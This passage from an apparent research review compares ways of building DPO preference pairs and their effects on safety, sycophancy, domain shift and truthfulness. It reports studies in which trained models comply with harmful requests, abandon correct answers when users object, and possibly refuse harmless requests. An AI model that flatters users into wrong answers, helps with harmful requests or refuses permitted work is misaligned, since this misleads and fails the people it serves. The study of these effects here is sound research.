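| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| The original annotators | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| The original annotators, corrected by a reward model | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The original human rankings beat GPT-4o's by 1.8 points on chat and 0.2 on summaries. With about 4,000 test prompts, each win rate has a sampling error of about 0.8 points, so neither difference is conclusive. On chat, neither set of rankings improved the model much, perhaps because it had already been trained with SFT on the answers annotators preferred.

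The paper's main comparison uses the third row as its "human" result, but those labels aren't purely human. The researchers trained a reward model on the original rankings, then reversed every pair in which it scored the rejected response higher. They reversed 25% of the chat pairs and 20% of the summary pairs, which raised the win rate on chat by 4.7 points. This conflicts with the results of Yeh and Li, who also trained reward models on HH-RLHF. When they reversed the pairs with the lowest reward differences, the average score fell from 6.00 to 5.25. The two teams used different models and measures, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

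The corrected labels also have a built-in advantage because one reward model made them consistent. A model can learn a consistent preference more easily than the varied preferences of many people, even if the consistent preference is no closer to what those people want.

### Mixing human labels with cheaper ones

Xu and colleagues designed their method to spend a small amount of human effort where GPT-4o is most likely to be wrong:

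1. GPT-4o ranks every pair.
2. A reward model trains on those rankings and then scores the same pairs.
3. Where the reward model strongly contradicts GPT-4o, a program reverses the pair. People rank the pairs with the next-strongest disagreement.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the pairs that the previous reward model and GPT-4o agreed about.
5. After several rounds on a quarter of the data, the last reward model ranks the whole dataset for DPO.

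The researchers simulated human ranking of 6% of the chat pairs and 7% of the summary pairs by looking up the corrected labels. This gave win rates of 58.1% for chat and 62.3% for summaries, both higher than with the fully human-ranked data. Adding the same number of human labels to randomly chosen pairs gave only 52.5% and 59.8%, so on chat most of the gain came from the targeting and relabeling. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the first ranker, the summary win rate was almost the same, at 62.4%.

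In the mixed version, a single reward model ranked every pair, which again makes the labels more consistent, so beating the fully human-ranked data doesn't mean that GPT-4o's preferences were better. A reward model had also cleaned the simulated annotators' labels, and real annotators' labels would be noisier.

Simply pooling two sources does little to correct the larger one. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 40% of cases and a judge model in 80%. If 1% of the pairs have human labels and the rest have the judge's, the longer answer wins in 79.6% of the combined data. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use the human pairs to estimate the judge's bias and then subtract it. The judge also ranks the n human-ranked pairs, and the loss becomes

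$$L = L_{\text{judge}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\left[\ell_i(\text{judge's order}) - \ell_i(\text{human order})\right]$$

Here L_judge is the ordinary DPO loss on the pairs that only the judge ranked, and ℓ is the DPO loss on a single pair. The weight w corrects for any difference between the answers people compared and those the judge compared. In the length example, the correction removes the 40-point bias and brings the estimate back to 40%.

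When the judge and the person agree, the bracket is zero. When they disagree, it simplifies to β times the margin in the human order, so the correction pushes that margin up equally hard however large it already is. A flexible model could therefore lower the loss without limit by memorising a few human-ranked pairs. Xia and colleagues report that their methods improved on simple mixing for sentiment, summaries and dialogue, and came close to training on clean labels for every pair. In some tests, the "clean" labels came from a model because human labels weren't available.

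A developer could try the same correction with an answer key as the cheap source of labels. But the key would have to rank every pair that people compared, and it can't rank two correct explanations. The correction would therefore apply only to pairs with one right and one wrong answer, where the key's rankings need the least correction. For other pairs, human judgments would add new information instead of correcting the key. It may be simpler to use the key to rank right answers over wrong ones and have annotators compare right answers with each other. Xu and colleagues and Xia and colleagues tested mixtures of human and judge labels, so their results don't show how well this would work.

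### What a fair comparison must hold constant

A fair test of human judgment against an answer key could start with 10,000 questions whose answers have been checked. One model would write a right and a wrong answer to each, similar in length. Annotators would compare the two without seeing the key, which would cost about $3,600 at 36 cents per pair. Two copies of the same model would then train on these pairs, one using the key's rankings and the other using the annotators'. If the annotators agreed with the key on 85% of pairs, the two datasets would rank only 1,500 pairs differently, and any lasting difference between the models would have to come from those pairs.

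The next table shows how far three of the studies meet these conditions.

| Condition | Parikh and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Djuhera and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they compared | Two sources of rejected answers | People and GPT-4o as rankers | Five existing datasets |
| Prompts | Same | Same | Different |
| Number of pairs | Similar | Same | Different |
| Source of answers | Same for chosen, different for rejected | Same | Different |
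| Length | Same for chosen, not matched for rejected | Same two answers in each pair | Not matched |
| Starting model | Same | Same | Same |
| Tuning effort | Same remedies tried for both | Same settings | Same settings |

The study by Xu and colleagues comes closest to meeting the conditions on the list, but it compared people with a judge model and had no answer key. Parikh and colleagues controlled most of the conditions but had no human comparisons. The datasets that Djuhera and colleagues tested differ in almost every respect. HelpSteer, with its human scores, raised the Llama model's average by only 0.4 points, while the Tülu 3 data raised it by 3.9. But HelpSteer is much smaller, its pairs are often nearly tied, and about a third of its prompts are of average quality or worse, so the result is weak evidence about human judgment. The match between the Tülu 3 data and pairs ranked by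 model size is also weak evidence, because the two had the same starting model but different answers.

Length can skew the comparison even when both kinds of pairs use the same answers. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* notes that the chosen answer in preference data is usually the longer one. If annotators favour length and the answer key doesn't, the model trained on human rankings may write longer answers and score higher with a judge that also favours length. Matching the lengths within each pair removes this effect.

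The starting model can reverse the effect of DPO. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) describes DPO on pairs in which people wrote both answers. After SFT on human-written answers, DPO moved the model's output away from human writing in all four settings. Without that SFT, DPO moved it closer in three of the four. If a comparison uses an SFT model for one kind of pair and an untuned model for the other, a difference in results could therefore come from the starting model rather than the pairs.

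Uneven tuning can easily hide a small difference between methods. In the mathematics study, the choice of remedy changed the scores for own-error descriptions by almost 8 points, about 50 times the final gap between the two methods. A researcher who tuned only one method, whichever it was, could have made it look clearly better.

A comparison that uses only DPO may also underrate human-annotated pairs, because human rankings are noisier than those from a good answer key. Xiao and colleagues describe DPO as highly sensitive to noisy pairs, whereas the separate reward model in RLHF can smooth out some of the noise.

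Comparisons of label-derived and human-annotated pairs should judge the trained models by the quality of their new answers. A less reliable measure is how often a model gives the chosen answer in a held-out pair a higher probability than the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* found that many well-known preference-tuned models do this less than 60% of the time. This rate rose with the win rate early in training, but the two moved in opposite directions once the model had drifted far from the reference model.

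Even a test that met every condition would be narrow. It would leave out the pairs that only people can rank, because both sources would use the same right and wrong answers, and it would ignore price, because both would supply the same number of pairs. A developer with $3,600 might want to compare 10,000 human rankings of any answers with every pair that a script can extract from the available labels. That comparison would have to let the prompts and the number of pairs differ, so it could show which was the better way to spend the money but couldn't isolate the reason.

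## Effects on safety and on unfamiliar tasks

Parikh and colleagues compared their two kinds of pairs only on the task used for training. Models trained on different sets of pairs can do equally well on familiar questions but respond differently to harmful requests or to questions unlike the training data.

### Seven ways to build the pairs

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, kept the prompts fixed and varied the source of the preferred and rejected answers. They trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, first with SFT on a mixture of ordinary and safety-related answers, then with DPO on 10,000 prompts. The prompts came from UltraFeedback for the general experiment and from SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, for the safety experiment.

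The researchers compared the original pairs with six other kinds. Three of these used the trained model's own answer as the rejected one and took the chosen answer from the dataset, GPT-4o or a larger open model. For the other three, a reward model picked the best and worst answers from a pool written by six models of similar size, by eleven models including GPT-4o, or by the trained model alone.

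The kind of preference pair hardly affected average scores on five tests of knowledge and common sense. Llama-3.1-8B averaged between 0.56 and 0.58 with all seven kinds, and Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.63 with each.

The models differed sharply in safety. The researchers gave each model 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 (least harmful) to 5. An attack counted as successful only if the answer scored 5. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is safer.

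| Pairs | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's chosen answer over own | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 | 57 |
| GPT-4o over own | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 | 54 |
| Larger model over own | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 | 55 |
| Best over worst, six models | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 | 28 |
| Best over worst, eleven models | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 | 22 |
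| Original pairs | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 | 26 |
| Best over worst, own answers | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 | 14 |

Pairs made entirely from the model's own answers gave the lowest rate for all six models. A single rate near 30% has a sampling error of about 5 points, so the 3-point lead for Qwen2 is weak evidence by itself, but chance is unlikely to explain the same result across all six models. Harmful prompts from HH-RLHF gave similar results.

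The order changes under a cruder measure, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. The pool of eleven models was then safest, with an average attack success rate of 36%, against 54% for the model's own answers. But this measure can miss refusals in unexpected words. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) tested a Brazilian-Portuguese model in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, and their automatic rule missed six of 218 answers. They read the six and found four refusals.

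### How different authors could cause the problem

Wang and colleagues think that the models learned to recognise an author instead of learning to be safe. Their explanation has five steps:

1. One source writes every chosen answer and the trained model writes every rejected one, so the authors' habits identify the preferred side, as in pairs ranked by model size.
2. Such habits are easy to detect. A linear classifier separated GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly. When the model had written both sides, the classifier's scores overlapped.
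3. DPO can use the same habits to widen the margin on every pair at once. With GPT-4o's answers on the chosen side, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. With the model's own answers on both sides, it fell slowly.
4. Once the loss is that low, the pairs have little further effect.
5. The model has learned a style, and it can comply with a harmful request in that style.

The fourth step follows from the DPO loss. A pair's weight in the next training step depends only on its current loss:

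$$\sigma(-\beta \cdot \text{margin}) = 1 - e^{-L_{\text{DPO}}}$$

As the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05, the weight falls from 0.50 to about 0.05. If style alone lowers the loss that far, any difference in safety between the answers has a tenth of its original influence.

Such habits can be strong. When the formatting classifier that Curci and colleagues used on size-ranked pairs was given answers to school mathematics problems, it ranked a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of authors and 100% of the time for another.

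Their theory also explains why a check on the whole dataset can miss the problem. Suppose the chosen answers come from a source that uses headings in 80% of mathematics answers and 30% of programming answers, and the rejected answers come from a source with those percentages reversed. If the dataset is split equally between the two subjects, both sources use headings 55% of the time, so headings look harmless. Within either subject, however, guessing from headings alone still picks the chosen answer 75% of the time.

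Wang and colleagues found that attack rates were lowest when the classifier could tell the two sides of a pair apart moderately well, and higher when it could do so easily or barely at all. They suggest that the safety signal in barely separable pairs is too weak or inconsistent.

They also could not identify which habit was responsible. The success rate was 51% before any correction, 49% after they matched the average lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% after they kept only pairs whose two answers were equally relevant to the prompt. With 100 test requests, each of these differences could be noise.

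### Whether anything checked the order

A simpler explanation for much of the difference is how the preferred answer was chosen. In the three kinds of pair with the highest attack rates, a rule picked the outside answer over the model's own without any check of which was safer. In the other four, a reward model or an annotator compared the two answers. Attack rates averaged 54–57% for the first three kinds and 14–28% for the other four.

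The pool of eleven models mixed authors and averaged 22%, only 8 points above the model's own answers, so a difference in authors can't by itself explain most of the gap. But drawing from a pool weakens the link between who wrote an answer and whether it is preferred. This comparison therefore doesn't rule out a harmful effect when one author writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones.

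An unchecked rule could easily get the order wrong. SafeRLHF's labels record which of two answers is safer, so the chosen answer may still be harmful. If the trained model refuses the same request, the rule ranks a harmful answer above a refusal. This explains the high rate for GPT-4o's answers less well, since GPT-4o would presumably refuse most harmful requests. But when GPT-4o and the trained model both refuse, their answers differ only in style, much as Wang and colleagues suppose.

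In their methods, Wang and colleagues describe pairing GPT-4o's answers with the model's own and using a reward model to choose the preferred answer in each pair. They leave these pairs out of their full table of safety results.

Other work suggests that checking the chosen answers matters. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) paired a stronger model's successful refusals with a small model's own failures. DPO on these pairs raised the small model's rate of safe answers from 32% to 73% on requests about a group absent from training. This shows that DPO can improve safety with answers from two different models when the chosen answer really is the safe one.

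Training can also fail when the same model wrote both answers in each pair. Menezes and colleagues trained their model to prefer its own refusals over its own harmful answers, with β at 0.1. By the end of training, the margin was about 10, so the ratio of the two answers' probabilities had shifted by a factor of about 30,000. The model still refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

Displacement doesn't explain this failure, because the refusals had become about 5,000 times as likely on average. A long text can be so improbable at first that its probability remains negligible even after this increase. Menezes and colleagues point out that the margin compares two given texts, whereas a model writing freely must first generate an opening word, and theirs kept generating one that led to compliance. SFT on refusals did work, and a later version of the model refused 97% of 218 requests.

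### Who labelled the original pairs

Wang and colleagues call their original datasets human-labelled, which is wrong for UltraFeedback. GPT-4 scored its answers, and the paper they cite for it has "scaled AI feedback" in its title. *DCRM* (2025), which sorts preference datasets by source, lists UltraFeedback among those with answers from different models and preferences from a reward model.

Their general-task results therefore compare one set of model judgments with several rules and another model's judgments, and don't test human-annotated pairs. For the safety experiment, Wang and colleagues attribute the SafeRLHF preferences to people, so the 26% average is their closest result to a human baseline. Models still wrote the answers in that experiment, and the paper uses "human-chosen" for the responses that people picked.

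If the description of SafeRLHF is right, pairs of the model's own answers ranked by a reward model beat human-annotated pairs by 11 points on average. The two sets of pairs differ in both the answers and the ranker, so the result doesn't show that the reward model ranked answers for safety better than people did.

### Behaviour that the pairs don't show

A model may learn more than style from fixed authors. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They tried 11 objections, from "Are you sure?" to flat contradiction, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model had first answered correctly. OLMo-3-7B gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

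In about half of that model's DPO pairs, the chosen answer comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. Ettinger and colleagues had combined these with pairs judged by GPT because the two kinds improved different skills. When Blank and colleagues trained on the size-ranked pairs alone, the rate was 35%. When they swapped the chosen and rejected answers, it fell to 0.6%. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone raised the rate less than half as much as training on the full data.

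The larger Qwen model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, but the training data contained no examples of this behavior. Only 4% of the data had more than one turn of conversation, and a search found 11 examples in which a user corrected a fact. Chosen answers endorsed the user's view no more often than rejected ones (5.9% compared with 6.4%).

This fits the DPO loss, which favours whatever the author of the chosen answers is more likely to write than the author of the rejected ones. That can include differences the developer did not intend. Across 15 pairs of authors, the log ratio of their rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the trained models. SFT on the chosen answers had a much smaller effect, which suggests that most of the effect came from the contrast with the rejected answers.

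Blank and colleagues filtered out up to 60,000 pairs that a detection method had flagged, but the model still gave in about as often. The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset.

A similar process might cause the high attack rates. If larger models tend to give fuller and more willing answers to ordinary requests, training a small model to prefer those answers to its own could make it more willing in general. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why controlling for length and formatting had so little effect.

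### Trained on Reddit, tested on the news

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained models on preferences from one field and tested them on another. The three shifts were from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from requests about cybercrime to requests about violence. They used the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

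They also used a fixed rule to make pairs for the new field. A 70-billion-parameter Llama teacher model wrote three answers to each prompt. Each was paired as the chosen answer with the dataset's original reference as the rejected one. This reverses the usual label-derived pair, where the reference is preferred.

For summaries and advice, GPT-5-nano compared each trained model's answer with a human reference. The table gives Llama's win rates for summaries, in percent. The generalisation gap is the win rate on Reddit posts minus the win rate on news. GRPO here is reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the same pairs.

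| Training | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 |
| SFT on Reddit | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| SFT, then DPO, on Reddit | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO, on Reddit | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |
| SFT on the teacher's news summaries | 95.7 | 83.4 | 12.3 |
| The same, then DPO on teacher-over-reference pairs | 95.8 | 78.5 | 17.3 |

DPO on human-annotated Reddit pairs raised the news score by 22 points over SFT, so much of what the model learned carried over to news. The Reddit score rose even more, which made the gap between the two scores about eight times GRPO's. Karouzos and colleagues describe DPO as overspecialised because of this gap, but the two methods scored almost the same on news.

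Rule-made pairs from news articles gave a much higher news score than human-annotated pairs from another field. Most of that advantage came from using news data. When the teacher wrote the chosen summaries for Reddit posts instead of news articles, DPO reached only 62.9% on news. Training on a tenth of the teacher's news data gave 77.1%, nearly as high as training on all of it.

However, the contrast with the reference did not help. Plain SFT on the teacher's summaries scored 4.9 points higher on news than SFT followed by DPO. DPO also made OLMo less safe. An automatic filter passed 95.6% of OLMo's answers to requests about violence after SFT on the teacher's answers, but only 63.1% after DPO. Llama stayed above 95%, and two other preference losses did not cause such a drop in OLMo, so the harm depends on both the model and the loss.

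To justify always choosing the teacher's answer, Karouzos and colleagues had GPT-5-nano compare the two answers in 200 pairs. It rated the teacher's summary above the original reference in 96.5% of them. For cooking advice, the figure was 97.5%. If these ratings are right, choosing the reference instead would have put nearly every pair in the wrong order.

The judge, a language model, may be wrong. The references are the short highlights published with news articles, and the judge may prefer prose written by another model. It also scored the trained models, so its preferences affected the results twice. Three people per field checked its choices on 60 pairs of advice and agreed with them 62–80% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another, but nobody checked its choices on summaries.

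The judge also missed problems with tone. Models trained on engineering preferences answered cooking questions like engineers, for example by describing the vegetables under a roast turkey as a way to manage fat and smoke. When the judge was told to expect a cook's voice, the engineering-trained DPO model's score fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, while the score of the model trained on the teacher's cooking advice rose from 75.5% to 79.0%.

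High-scoring models produced less varied summaries. The researchers sampled 16 summaries of each article and measured how much their meanings differed, with 0 meaning no difference. Variety was 0.46 after SFT on Reddit and 0.24 after DPO. With the teacher's summaries, it was 0.07 after SFT, with or without DPO, so the teacher's data reduced variety even without rejected summaries. After GRPO, it was 0.25.

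The models also copied the teacher's template. About 10% of their summaries used the same sequence of stock phrases, beginning with "The article discusses", compared with 10.5% of the teacher's summaries and about 0.2% of human references. Copying the template may not matter much for news summaries, but it would in creative writing.

### From option letters to free text

Pairs made from multiple-choice options are useful in practice only if the training carries over to questions without options. For the quadratic equation, training on the pair "A over B" raises the probability of the letter A after a prompt that lists four answers. The pair doesn't contain the text "x = −2, x = 7", so any improvement on the open question must come indirectly, through parameters the two tasks share. A pair made from the option texts trains the model on words it would need in its own answer.

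No study described here has tested this with preference pairs. The nearest evidence, from other training methods, favours written answers. *Omni-Thinker* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one model to finish its reasoning with a letter and another to finish with the full answer. On MMLU-Pro questions without options, the letter model got 41% right and the full-text model got 51%. When the options were present, the letter model was only slightly better than the full-text model.

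*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrote hard open-ended problems in easier formats, collected the model's correct solutions, and used them for SFT. Accuracy on the original problems was 11.1% after training on multiple-choice questions with four options, 15.5% with ten options, and 18.9% with a fill-in-the-blank format. Some learning carried over to the original problems, and more did when the model could rely less on recognising the answer. Guo and colleagues had already found that even the number of options affects what carries over from one multiple-choice test to another.

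A high training reward doesn't show that a model will answer well in free text, so a developer has to test that directly. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) trained models to answer with an option, a short text or a list. Across all of them, the final training reward had a weak negative correlation with later performance (−0.27), which could well be chance.

An answer key may be the wrong training signal for tasks with no single right answer. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with an answer checker and with a reward model. Training on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics with a checker. The gains on open-ended tasks from training with a checker levelled off, whichever prompts were used. *Lifted State Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a smaller effect in the same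 direction. On writing and role-play, GRPO rewarded for correctness scored 7.45, below the untrained model, while DPO scored 7.59. If DPO on label-derived pairs behaves like training with a checker, those pairs should help with mathematics much more than with conversation, but this has not been tested.

### Truthfulness, calibration and excessive refusal

In Wang and colleagues' study, the different types of preference pairs produced nearly equal average scores but different truthfulness scores. Averaged over the six models, TruthfulQA scores were 0.52 with pairs that preferred GPT-4o's answers to the model's own, 0.49 with the original pairs, and 0.46 with the model's own answers ranked by a reward model. The order was nearly reversed in the safety experiment. For Mistral v0.3, using GPT-4o's answers instead of only the model's own raised the TruthfulQA score from 0.39 to 0.50 but lowered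 the score on MMLU, a knowledge test, from 0.43 to 0.37, so the average stayed at 0.50.

Pairs with fixed authors don't always improve truthfulness. When Curci and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, its TruthfulQA score rose by 4.5 points with judged pairs and by an average of 0.3 with size-ranked pairs. TruthfulQA also measures only part of truthfulness. The models that Blank and colleagues tested could answer correctly but switched to wrong answers under pressure, which a test that takes one answer per question can't detect.

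Neither Wang and colleagues nor Karouzos and colleagues measured calibration, and Yao and colleagues measured it only on the kinds of task they had trained their models on. It is still unclear whether the confidence of a model trained on label-derived pairs matches its accuracy on unfamiliar questions.

A more serious gap in the safety results is that they don't measure excessive refusal. A model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would get a perfect 0% in Wang and colleagues' test. Their safest models may have become safer partly by refusing more harmless requests too, but readers can't tell from the published rates. Brito and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation, since they used no harmless prompts.

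*Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) measured both safety and excessive refusal while varying the mixture of harmful and harmless requests in 240 DPO pairs. DPO shifted the balance between the two but did not consistently improve it. In SFT, Menezes and colleagues raised the share of general data from 10% to 50%. Wrongly refused requests fell from 32.4% to 5.9%, but refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 100% to 87.5%, a difference of two requests in a set of 16.
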